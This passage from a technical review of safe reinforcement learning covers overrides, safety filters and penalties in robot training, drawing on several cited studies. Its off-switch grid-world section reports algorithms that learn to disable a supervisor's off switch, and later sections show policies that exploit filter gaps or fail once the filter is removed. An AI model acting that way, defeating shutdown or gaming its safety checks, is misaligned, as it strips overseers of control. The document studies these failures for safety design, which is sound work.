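In this equation, a is the action the robot executes. The reward formula determines R(s, a) and physics determines the next state s′, whether the policy or an override chose a. The maximum is taken over all next actions, including those an override would block. P_A therefore does not appear in the equation, and the solution is the same as in a world without overrides. The policy picks the action with the highest Q, so it is the best policy for that world, even though all the training took place with overrides.

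Sarsa can be extended to overrides in two ways, because its target contains a next action that could be either the proposed or the executed one. Langlois and Everitt call the version with the proposed action virtual Sarsa. It leads to the same solution as Q-learning, for the same reason. The version with the executed action, empirical Sarsa, satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A(· | π, s′)

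An override at any later step now changes the value of the current action. But the policy still picks the action a with the highest Q(s, a), which is the value of a if the robot executes it, so the choice does not account for overrides of the current action. In the warehouse, empirical Sarsa keeps the robot indoors because it takes future shutdowns into account. If the robot is out in the rain anyway, its policy still proposes to carry a box.

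Earlier work explained why some algorithms ignore overrides and others don't by whether they learn about the policy they are currently following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or about another one (off-policy, like Q-learning). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores overrides.

Another problem with Empirical Sarsa is that its equations may have no solution. In one example, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 looks better than both unless the policy chooses it every time. If the policy does choose it every time, an override replaces it with action 2, and the value of action 3 drops to −0.8. Action 1 then looks best, which favors changing the policy again. No policy in this example is optimal according to its own values.

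### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two small grid worlds, both adapted from earlier work. In the first, an agent must reach a goal by passing through a square where a supervisor permanently stops it in half of all runs. The agent can prevent this by first detouring to a button that disables the supervisor's off switch. In the second, a four-by-two grid, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random move replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, and the random moves mostly lead away from the goal.

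Both worlds therefore contain an override that lowers the return. A designer would want the agent to leave the off switch and the whisky alone, but no algorithm did both.

| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone because they do not account for the supervisor's stops, and they drank the whisky because they do not account for the loss of control either. The other two algorithms accounted for both effects. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests. It disabled the switch more often towards the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

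The results match the theory closely, but the theory's assumptions were easy to satisfy here. Each algorithm could store a separate value or preference for every combination of state and action, and it had millions of steps to visit them. A robot with a camera never sees the same state twice, so its network has to estimate most values from similar situations.

Many robots also learn with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make actions with good outcomes more likely. These methods don't fit neatly into either half of the table. In a further test, Langlois and Everitt used a device that mostly executed the actions a policy ranked lowest. The rewards for the three available actions were 1, 0 and −1. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE,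 an early policy-gradient method, split its proposals between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54, which is worse than if it had ignored the device. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work. Orseau and Armstrong were already unsure whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible, and the evolution strategy's behaviour suggests that at least some need changes.

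Q-learning can learn to avoid the whisky if the designer changes which actions are recorded in the training data. In the experiment, the data contained the random moves that the drunk agent executed. If the designer instead records the moves the agent proposed, stumbling becomes part of how the environment responds, like ice on a road. Q-learning then learns that proposed moves work badly after a drink, and avoids the whisky. A designer could get the desired behaviour in both environments by recording proposed actions for the whisky and executed actions for the off switch. This works only if the override depends only on the state and the action the policy proposes there. A supervisor who inspects the whole policy reacts to information that no single training record contains.

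Robot designers therefore have to decide which overrides a robot should learn about. A worn gearbox is like the whisky, because the robot should notice that its commands no longer have their usual effect, while a supervisor's stop button is like the off switch.

### A filter that costs no return

Oh and colleagues proved that a good enough safety filter, left on during training and afterwards, does not limit how well a robot can eventually do its task. Engineers often assume that filters do limit performance, and there are reports of robots that keep proposing unsafe actions, trigger the filter repeatedly, and alternate between their own command and the filter's.

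The theorem builds on their absolute ban on failure states. They take the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the robot inside that set. A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and has two properties:

φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a

φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe

The second property makes the filter the least restrictive one possible, because it never changes a safe action. When the robot proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)) and the next state follows from φ(s, a), so the best proposal is the one whose filtered version has the highest value. Since the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, the filtered proposals are exactly the safe actions, and choosing the best proposal is the same as choosing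 the best safe action. The Bellman optimality equation with the filter is the same as for a robot that can choose only safe actions, and it has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any policy that obeys the ban.

The theorem depends on the following assumptions, besides some technical conditions on the mathematical spaces involved:

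- The set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever is not empty, and every training run starts inside it.
- The physics and the reward function do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.
- The learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary Markov decision process, and its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, also hold behind the filter.
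- The same filter stays on after training.

These conditions are hard to meet on a real robot. Engineers who improve a filter halfway through training break the assumption that the filter stays the same, and so does a human supervisor who gets tired or becomes more trusting. A perfect filter is also hard to build. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their simulated test car had 40 or 72 dimensions of sensor readings, depending on the task.

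They therefore tested two approximate filters on tasks in which the car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious backup policy, and allowed the action if the car could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of how safe each state was. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with a constrained algorithm or with an ordinary learner whose runs ended at each violation. With both filters, the final return matched or exceeded that of these two comparison methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time near the wall, though the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning.

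These returns are consistent with the theorem but do not test its central claim, because nobody knows the best safe return for these tasks. The simulation-based filter is also imperfect, because it blocks any action from which its own backup policy cannot recover, even if a better driver could.

Caution of this kind can reduce return. Suppose a filter intervenes only when necessary, making the delivery robot wait for 2 steps when someone is in the way on the short route, which happens in 10% of runs. The average return of that route falls from 6 to 5.8. A more cautious filter makes the robot crawl through the whole corridor, which adds 5 steps to every run. The short route now returns 1, so the robot learns the long route, which returns 2. This is 3.8 points less per delivery than with the first filter.

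### Proposed and executed actions in the training record

The two theories seem to disagree about Q-learning. According to Langlois and Everitt, it learns the best policy for a world without overrides. According to the theorem of Oh and colleagues, it should learn the best policy for the world with the filter, because the theorem covers any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes, and they name Q-learning as an example.

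The explanation lies in which action is recorded for training. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning stores the executed action. Oh and colleagues call the records in their proof "executed tuples", but each record pairs the action the policy proposed with the reward and next state that the filtered action produced. The same algorithm therefore gets different data from the same run, depending on which action is stored.

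To see the difference, suppose that when a person blocks the short route after 2 steps, the delivery robot can now either drive on or wait 2 steps until the person has left. A collision loses 100 points. From that moment, waiting is worth −2 for the delay plus 8 for the rest of the trip, or 6 in total, while driving into the person is worth −100 + 8 = −92. Suppose the policy proposes to drive on and the filter makes the robot wait. The robot loses 2 points and the path clears. Recording the proposed action pairs this outcome with driving on, whereas recording the executed action pairs it with waiting.

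| Action in the record | Learned value of driving on | Learned value of waiting | What the policy proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Executed, filter sometimes lets the robot drive on | −92 | 6 | Waiting |
| Executed, filter never lets the robot drive on | Whatever it was at the start | 6 | Depends on the starting value |

When the training record contains the proposed actions, proposing to drive on has the same value as proposing to wait because both lead to the same outcome. Both proposals satisfy the theorem of Oh and colleagues, since the filter turns either one into the best safe action. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the policy together with its filter. A penalty of 1 point per correction would break the tie by lowering the value of proposing to drive on to 5, so the policy would propose to wait. The tie is a simple case of action aliasing, which the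 next section discusses along with measurements of how much trained policies depend on their filters.

When the record contains the executed actions, Q-learning can learn that driving on is terrible only if the robot sometimes does it. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof, like that of Orseau and Armstrong, requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. A filter that blocks every unsafe action violates this condition, so the proof no longer applies. The value of driving on then stays at its starting value. If all values start at 0, the policy will happen to wait, since waiting has a value of 6. But designers sometimes start with high values to encourage exploration. With a starting value of 20, the policy would keep proposing to drive on, the filter would stop it every time, and the error would never be corrected.

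Without a separate starting value for each situation, a neural network estimates the value of driving on towards a person from similar situations it has seen. In most of those, the corridor was empty and driving on worked well, so the estimate may be too high when a person is there, which is when a mistake would do the most harm.

Recording proposed actions avoids the problem with exploration. The robot can propose any action in any state any number of times, since the filter makes every proposal harmless. But for the same reason, the data don't show what the unsafe actions would have done.

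Recording the executed action does not by itself make a learner ignore the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the critic, which estimates values, evaluates proposed actions. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the critic evaluates executed actions. The second kind of learner still accounts for the filter, despite what Langlois and Everitt's result might suggest, because the next action in its target has also passed through the filter and each policy update takes into account how the filter changes a proposal. The paper proves that the best achievable value is the same in both designs.

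Some algorithms use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates the value of each state, not each action. With these algorithms, the two designs produce the same policy at every training step if they start from the same network weights. This is because the critic does not take the robot's action as input, and the policy update uses the probability of the proposed action in both designs.

To know whether a learner will adapt to a filter, an engineer therefore has to check in the code which action the algorithm stores and whether its estimate of future reward uses actions that have passed through the filter. Q-learning does not account for overrides when it stores executed actions and estimates future reward as if any action could be taken from the next step on.

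### Taking the filter away

In the example of the delivery robot that chooses only its route and cannot decide to wait, the reward function includes the collision penalty of 100. Without a filter, the short route returns 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4 and the long route returns 2, so the robot learns the long route, as the designer intended.

With a filter that stops the robot for people, the robot never hits anyone and never incurs the penalty. The short route still returns 5.8, so the robot learns to take it. If someone later removes the filter, the robot keeps taking the short route and hits a person in one delivery out of ten. The penalty meant to rule out this route remains in the reward function, but neither it nor a penalty of 100,000 could have affected what the robot learned, because the robot never hit anyone while the filter was in place.

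This matters even if the filter only partly fails. Suppose it misses one person in ten. The robot then loses 2 points in 9% of runs on the short route and 100 points in 1%, for an average return of 4.82. That is still far better than the long route, so even a robot trained with the faulty filter would choose the short route and hit someone in one delivery out of a hundred. The penalty would have to exceed 382 to make the long route the better choice, compared with 40 without any filter, because the robot incurs the penalty less often when the filter works most of the time.

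Oh and colleagues could fairly reply that their method has engineers keep the filter on. With the filter in place, the short route is the right choice, since it is faster and nobody gets hurt. A robot trained without the filter would needlessly take the long route once the filter was added. Whether this reply is enough depends on how certain it is that the filter will keep working through sensor faults, software updates and moves to new sites.

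| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, robot chooses only the route | 2 | 2 |
| Filter, robot chooses only the route | 5.8 | −4 |
| Robot also chooses whether to wait, and has learned what a collision costs | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The robot in the last row does well in both cases because it waits for people without needing the filter to stop it. It needs an action that the other two lack, and it needs experience of collisions, which a perfect filter on a real robot would prevent. A simulator can supply that experience without hurting anyone, if the simulated people step into the corridor about as often as real people do.

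## Experiments that train with a safety filter and then remove it

A robot trained with a safety filter can lose nearly all its skill when the filter is removed. In the simulations in *Safety Filtering While Training*, a small drone scored 212.6 out of 250 with its filter and 11.2 without it. When the correction penalty during training was 100 times as large, the drone scored 210.7 both with and without the filter, but it still broke its safety limits without it. Both results are related to how a filter chooses replacement actions.

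### How a filter picks the replacement

A cart on a straight track is enough to compare the main designs. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar system for its simplest test. The cart's position p must stay between −1 and 1, and it can accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit, so it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v. At p = 0.5 and v = 1, full braking stops it exactly at the limit. At p = 0.8 and the same speed, the cart is still within the limit but will reach 1.3 even with full braking.

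Reachability analysis works out which states are still recoverable. It measures harm as h = |p| − 1, which is positive only outside the limits, and gives each action the worst harm that will follow if the robot does its best from then on:

Q(s, a) = max(h(s), min Q(s′, a′))

The minimum is over the next actions a′. An action is safe if its value is at most 0. This Q reflects only the worst moment, whereas the Q in ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards.

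Filters based on this value differ in how they handle an unsafe proposal. One of the filters that Oh and colleagues tested hands control to a fallback policy trained only to keep the robot safe. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the closest action that a neural network rates as safe, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none within a fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to output the correction directly, and it kept every run safe on a simulated car. When they replaced the network with a search through 1,025 sampled actions, the filter took 18 times as long and 3% of runs ended in a violation.

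A control barrier function needs less calculation. An engineer supplies a function B that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter lets B shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

dB/dt ≥ −αB

For a cart moving right, B = 1 − p gives v ≤ α(1 − p), so the cart must slow down as it approaches the limit. On many robots the condition is linear in the action, and the filter can find the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that such filters can be much faster than predictive ones, but that a suitable function is hard to find and the condition doesn't guarantee that the motors can deliver the required action.

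A predictive filter makes a new plan at every step. It searches for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one, that respects every limit, and that ends in a state from which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot executes only the first command before the filter plans again. The drone's filter planned 0.4 seconds ahead, or 20 steps at 50 steps per second. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes a simpler method, which predicts where the robot would go if a backup controller took over. With this method, engineers don't have to define the whole safe set in advance, which is hard to do without making it too small.

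Shields do a similar job for models with a finite number of states, such as a map divided into squares. An algorithm marks the failure states, then marks every state where every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. This is exact for the map, but it protects the robot only if the map includes everything relevant to safety.

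Hand-written rules are simpler still. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, trained agents to play arcade games under rules such as not moving up when a car is directly above. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the program substitutes a random permitted one. The rules depend only on the current positions, so an agent can still get trapped. If every action is forbidden, the program picks one at random.

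### Training a drone with and without its filter

Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig trained a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors, to fly a figure eight in 5 seconds. The figure had amplitudes of 2 m, 0.5 m and 1 m in the three directions. At each of the 250 steps, the reward was

r = exp(−2 × distance²)

where the distance, in metres, is from the drone to the point where it should be. Perfect tracking earns 1 point per step, half a metre of error earns 0.61, and a metre earns 0.14.

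The safety limits were all in the filter, not in this formula. The filter capped speed at 2 m/s in each direction, tilt at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) and rotation at 2 radians per second, and it kept the drone inside a box 5% smaller than the figure eight. The drone couldn't follow the whole path without leaving the box, so the reward and the limits conflicted at the outer edges of the figure.

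Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained some policies without a filter, with a fixed penalty β for each step that broke a limit. For the others, they made three changes. A predictive filter corrected every unsafe action, the reward fell by α times the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions, and each run started from a state for which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained every variant with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, using five random seeds, and tested the trained policies from 100 starting points. The returns below leave out all penalties.

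| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 16.4 |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% | 10.0 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% | 3.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
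| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

A drone would score a return of 11.2 if it stayed about 1.25 m from its target for the whole flight, and 212.6 if it stayed 28 cm away. With a small correction penalty, the policy had learned to fly only in combination with the filter.

At α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14.0 to 50.0 when the filter was off, so some flights must have gone much worse. Every policy in the table broke limits when flown without a filter, although larger penalties of either kind reduced violations. These violations do not affect the return because the reward formula does not include the limits.

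Adding a filter to a policy that had trained without one also lowered its score, from 222.1 to 200.2 when β was 0. Part of this loss was unavoidable because the limits rule out part of the path. But a policy that had trained with the filter scored 214.1 under the same limits, so about 14 of the 22 lost points came from training without the filter. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit to the filter-free training recovered most of those 14 points. However, 67% of the training steps then broke a limit, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real drone.

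The filtered policies broke limits in about 0.2% of training steps and never in the test flights with the filter on. Violations were possible in training because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Filtering made each training step take about five times as long. Training with filtered actions and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, so it probably took longer overall than ordinary training. On a physical robot, the number of flights usually matters more than the computing time.

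Without a filter, ending each run at the first violation, the usual remedy, prevented the policies from converging. These policies broke limits in most of their steps, so their runs would presumably have been very short.

### Chattering and the flights on a real drone

If the cart's policy doesn't account for the filter, it might propose full acceleration towards the wall until the filter brakes, then accelerate again as soon as there is room. Engineers call the resulting jerky motion chattering. It wastes energy and wears out motors, and the filter causes it even when it is working correctly.

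Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how fast the executed commands changed over a flight. With the filter on, the policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 16.4, with a standard deviation of 17.0 across runs. Training with the filter lowered the score to 7.5 at α = 1 and 3.8 at α = 10. Training without the filter but with a violation penalty of 1 lowered it to 3.2, but that policy had the lowest return with the filter on. Chattering also decreased in all variants when the filter accounted for two future proposals instead of one.

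The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie around a flat figure eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375. They had trained the policies in a simulator with varied physics and added noise, and they flew each variant five times.

| Training | Return in flight | Rate of change of commands | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
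| No filter, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over training with no filter and no penalty. The gain over training with a simple violation penalty was about 1%, and the flights were less smooth. All the returns in this table come from flights with the filter on, so the collapse to 11.2 has been shown only in simulation.

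### Why the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions

Suppose a filter limits the delivery robot to 0.5 m/s near people, and the robot does best at 0.3 m/s because its parcel slides around at higher speeds. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s all become 0.5 m/s and earn the same reward. This is called action aliasing, which Markgraf and colleagues define for filters that choose the closest safe action. If several unsafe proposals lie on a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, the filter moves them all to the same point on the edge.

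Many algorithms improve a policy by using the critic, the network that estimates values, to find which small change to an action would raise its value. Above 0.5 m/s an accurate critic gives every proposal the same value, so no small change raises it. A policy that proposes 2 m/s can therefore stay there and never find the better speed of 0.3 m/s. With several action dimensions, the policy loses this guidance only in the direction perpendicular to the edge, so the same robot could still learn to steer.

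A correction penalty of w × (proposed speed − 0.5)² restores the incentive to slow down. Slowing down slightly reduces the penalty by 3w points per m/s at 2 m/s, and by 0.2w at 0.6 m/s. The policy moves back to the limit, and from there the ordinary reward leads it to 0.3 m/s. A fixed penalty per correction lowers the value of all unsafe proposals equally, so 0.6 m/s is no better than 2 m/s. The robot then has to propose a speed below the limit by chance before it can learn that doing so avoids the penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalties that grew with the correction often did better than fixed penalties or none.

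Aliasing also explains how a policy can score 212.6 with a filter and 11.2 without it. While the filter is on, a proposal just beyond the limit and one far beyond it have the same effect. Without the filter, the robot executes whichever proposal the policy happened to learn.

In theory, any correction penalty above zero should prevent this. Instead of each unsafe action, the policy could propose the filter's replacement, which has the same outcome and incurs no penalty. An optimal policy would therefore never trigger the filter, whether α is 0.1 or 10. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument but warn that it doesn't guarantee the same of trained policies. Their results confirm the warning, since after limited training the size of the penalty determined whether the drone could fly without the filter.

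Very large penalties can also reduce the return. PPO adds randomness to its actions while it learns, so a policy that operates close to a limit will sometimes cross it by accident and be penalized. Training therefore favors policies that stay further from the limit, which is probably why the return with the filter fell from 214.1 at α = 1 to 202.4 at α = 100.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

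Markgraf and colleagues compared two designs, one with the filter in the environment and one with it in the last layer of the policy. Aliasing affects both, but at different points in the calculation.

When the filter is part of the environment, the critic's values are flat beyond the limit. This is often less harmful in practice than it sounds, because a network's estimates are never perfectly flat and a small error may happen to push the policy in the right direction. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, so it has no flat region. But the algorithm has to calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For a proposal of 2 m/s, that effect is exactly zero because the filter would also reduce 2.1 m/s to 0.5 m/s, and an error in the critic can't make it nonzero.

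The experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's energy system. The researchers trained each variant seven times. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on three tasks, while treating it as part of the policy worked slightly better on the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With A2C, whose policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the two designs gave the same returns, as the researchers had proved they would.

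A correction penalty in the reward cannot fix the design with the filter in the policy, because the zero remains in the calculation. Markgraf and colleagues tested two alternatives. One adds the squared distance between the proposal and its replacement directly to the training loss, which pulls proposals back to the edge of the safe set but no further. The other trains a second critic to predict all future corrections, which can pull proposals inside the safe set. On each TD3 task, at least one of these matched or outperformed the filter in the environment with a correction penalty. However, designs with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

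With A2C, correction penalties clearly raised the return on the pendulum and the quadrotor, raised it slightly in the building, and lowered it slightly in the obstacle task. When a robot balances, the best action is usually well inside the safe set, so moving away from the edge also helps with the task. The shortest way around an obstacle runs right beside it, so a penalty that keeps the robot away from the edge makes the route longer. A designer therefore can't copy a penalty weight from one task to another without testing it.

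Markgraf and colleagues cite the earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues for performance problems linked to aliasing, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues cite it as evidence that filters speed up learning and occasionally improve the final result. These seemingly conflicting findings are compatible because a filter keeps the robot from losing practice time to crashes but also hides the differences between unsafe proposals.

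### Policies that keep their filter

Most other experiments leave the filter on throughout, so they measure what the filter contributes to training rather than what the policy can do alone. In Oh and colleagues' car tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, the car without a filter had fewer violations as training went on, so it was learning to avoid walls and pillars by itself. The tests do not show whether the cars with filters also learned this or relied on the filter.

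The quality of the filter also affected the final result. In the task of driving fast around a circle, the car whose filter simulated each action earned a clearly higher return than the car whose filter relied on a network's estimate. In the task of reaching a goal among pillars, the two cars earned nearly equal returns. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter mattered less there because many starting points had a clear path to the goal.

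Zhang and colleagues tested their learned filter on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to follow speed commands while keeping its whole body out of an area reserved for people. The reward had no term for entering this area. An unfiltered walking policy stayed out in 80.4% of runs. The policy trained with the filter stayed out in 99.95% and earned 97% of the unfiltered policy's return.

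In a harder test, the robot received a push at the start of each run. The unfiltered robot stayed out of the protected area in 21.5% of runs and the filtered one in 85.5%. The average return fell from 123.2 to 80.0 because the filtered robot sometimes gave up its balance and toppled away from the protected area. Someone who read only the reward function would not expect this, since falling lowers the reward and the formula doesn't mention people.

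Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy without exposing it to the filter's corrections, then used the two together. On the simulated car, the average return was 8.96, compared with 19.20 for joint training, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. The size of the loss in return is uncertain, with only three training runs and a standard deviation of 5.21, but the drone showed a loss too. A new policy trained behind a finished filter did almost as well as joint training, with a return of 18.46 and no violations. Engineers can therefore reuse a filter for a new policy more easily than they can add a new filter to an old policy.

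A filter usually needs a model or a simulator before training starts. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the filter on the robot's own data. Several networks learn to predict how the robot moves, and the filter treats a situation as dangerous when their predictions disagree. At first, the filter confines the robot to a small familiar region. The robot collects data there, the predictions improve, and the next version of the filter allows a larger region.

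In ten training runs on a cart with a balancing pole, the method caused at most one failure per run. On both the cart and a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three comparison methods. On the walker, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm, but less than a method with no safety mechanism. The familiar region also grew less on the walker than on the cart, and Eisele and colleagues say that exploring systems with many dimensions is a weakness of the method. They retrain the policy from scratch after each change to the filter to avoid poor local solutions, but this also means that every policy runs with the filter it trained with.

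All of these filters prevent accidents that a robot would have to experience to learn from a penalty. Nikonova and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simple road-crossing game. Agents with safety rules earned 1 point for crossing and nothing for a collision. Another agent, without rules, earned the same point for crossing but lost a point whenever a car hit it. It did no better than the agents with rules or an agent with neither rules nor a penalty. The comparison covers only one game and one penalty size, so it is weak evidence about penalties in general.

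One agent in *Don't do it* applied rules only to the random moves it made to explore. The rules did not restrict its deliberate choices, so it could still learn from its mistakes, and they had less effect as it explored less. Nikonova and colleagues warn that this agent may act unsafely in a new state, and offer a second version that applies the rules to every move during training.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

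A safety filter based on a wrong model can be too strict or too permissive. Zhang and colleagues trained policies for a cart on a track through barrier filters that assumed the cart could change its speed instantly. At p = 0.5, the cart can stop in time only if its speed is at most 1. A filter with α = 0.5 limits the speed there to 0.25, which is needlessly slow, while one with α = 3 allows 1.5, which is too fast to stop in time.

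| Filter during training and testing | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 100% | −219.40 |
| Wrong model, α = 0.5 | 99.95% | −241.39 |
| Wrong model, α = 3 | 0% | −187.46 |

In this task the reward is highest at p = 2 and p = −2, outside the limits, and nothing in the reward function discourages leaving the safe region. The policy behind the filter with α = 3 left that region in every run, and so earned more reward than any safe policy could. A gap in a filter is therefore more dangerous if the reward increases on the other side, because training will tend to lead the policy through it.

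The humanoid tests included filters with the same simplification, added to a policy that had trained without them. In the walking task, 99.95% of runs stayed safe with the most cautious setting and 94.8% with the most permissive. When something pushed the robot, the share of safe runs ranged from 84.5% to 60.1%. A push changes the robot's speed suddenly and limits what its legs can do next, so a model that assumes instant speed changes describes it badly.

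Learned filters also make errors. The filter in *FAITH* normally trains partly on recordings of an emergency policy that tries to minimise harm. Without those recordings, the average share of safe runs on the cart fell from 100% to 83.9%, and the standard deviation between training runs was 27.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the network had to judge actions unlike any in its data. When they cut the maximum weight on safety to a quarter during the filter's training, almost no runs stayed safe.

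A predictive filter's guarantee holds only if the errors in its model stay below a fixed allowance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest error of 0.0205 in their first simulations and 0.1267 in the experiments with the real drone. They considered many of the large errors outliers and set the allowance to 0.0515, because allowing for all of them would have made the filter much more restrictive. The guarantee therefore did not cover the worst errors they had already observed. At α = 1, 6.3% of training steps broke a limit in the simulator for the real drone, compared with 0.22% before. The added noise, the varied physics and the softened limits all contributed, so model error can't account for the whole difference.

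There is much less evidence about faulty sensors. On the physical humanoid, a laser scanner measured the surroundings 10 times per second while the controller issued 50 commands per second, so most commands relied on an old scan. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between scans. Zhang and colleagues showed that the robot could recover from a light push and, after a strong one, fall away from boxes that stood in for a person. They report no safety statistics for the physical robot and list the unmeasured effects of sensor noise and delays as a limitation.

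### If the filter always stays on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't consider dependence on a filter a problem if the filter also runs after training, as the theorem of Oh and colleagues requires. The approach in *Turning Safety into Competence* depends on using the same filter throughout, so that the policy learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary corrections. This argument is well supported with respect to performance, since the drone's best return with a filter, 214.1, came from a policy that could hardly fly without one.

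The required reliability can be estimated from the drone's returns. The policy trained with α = 1 scores 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it, while the policy trained with α = 10 scores 210.7 with or without it. If the filter is missing in a fraction f of flights, the first policy averages 214.1 − 182.9f, which falls below 210.7 once f exceeds 1.9%. An operator who cares only about the return would therefore do better with the first policy if the filter works in more than about 98% of flights, which doesn't seem a demanding standard.

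But the return doesn't measure what happens to the drone or the people below it. Using α = 10 instead of 1 lowers the return by 3.4 points, or 1.6%, but the drone can usually keep flying if the filter fails. That trade-off seems worthwhile for almost any machine that can hurt someone. The higher α also reduces chattering by about half while the filter works, so it has some benefit even if the filter never fails. The protection is only partial, though, because the α = 10 policy still broke limits without the filter.

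A filter that is always on also has to stay the same. If an update makes it stricter, an existing policy is in much the same position as the car that had never experienced its filter's corrections, whose return was less than half as high. A more permissive filter lets through proposals that the old one corrected, and training with a small correction penalty does little to keep those proposals sensible. In both cases, engineers would need to test the policy again with the new filter, and probably retrain it.

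Leaving the filter on doesn't help someone who reuses only the reward function. In the first row of the simulation table, a drone trained on the reward function alone tracked the path well but broke a limit in 82.8% of its training steps.

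## Robot experiments with penalties, constraints and terminations

A walking robot that will run without a filter needs its limits built into the policy during training, through penalties, constraints or terminations. Researchers who compare these options usually test their own new method against an older one that they also set up, so it matters how much tuning each method received.

### Terminating by chance on a small quadruped

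Solo-12 is a light four-legged robot with twelve joints, whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton metres (Nm) of torque. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained it with PPO, rewarding it only for following speed and turning commands. They turned every other requirement into constraints, more than 60 in total because each joint and foot has its own. The safety constraints cover collisions of the knees and base, the force of each foot on the ground, and the torque, speed and acceleration of each joint. Style constraints, such as keeping the body level, apply only on flat ground.

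CaT stands for "Constraints as Terminations", but a violation does not send the robot back to the start. Instead, it reduces the reward that counts from that moment on. For each constraint, the algorithm calculates

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

with the fraction capped at 1. It then takes the largest δ of all the constraints and multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. On average, this has the same effect as ending the run with probability δ. The factor p is 1 for collisions and foot forces. For all other constraints it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can break them early on and learn to recover.

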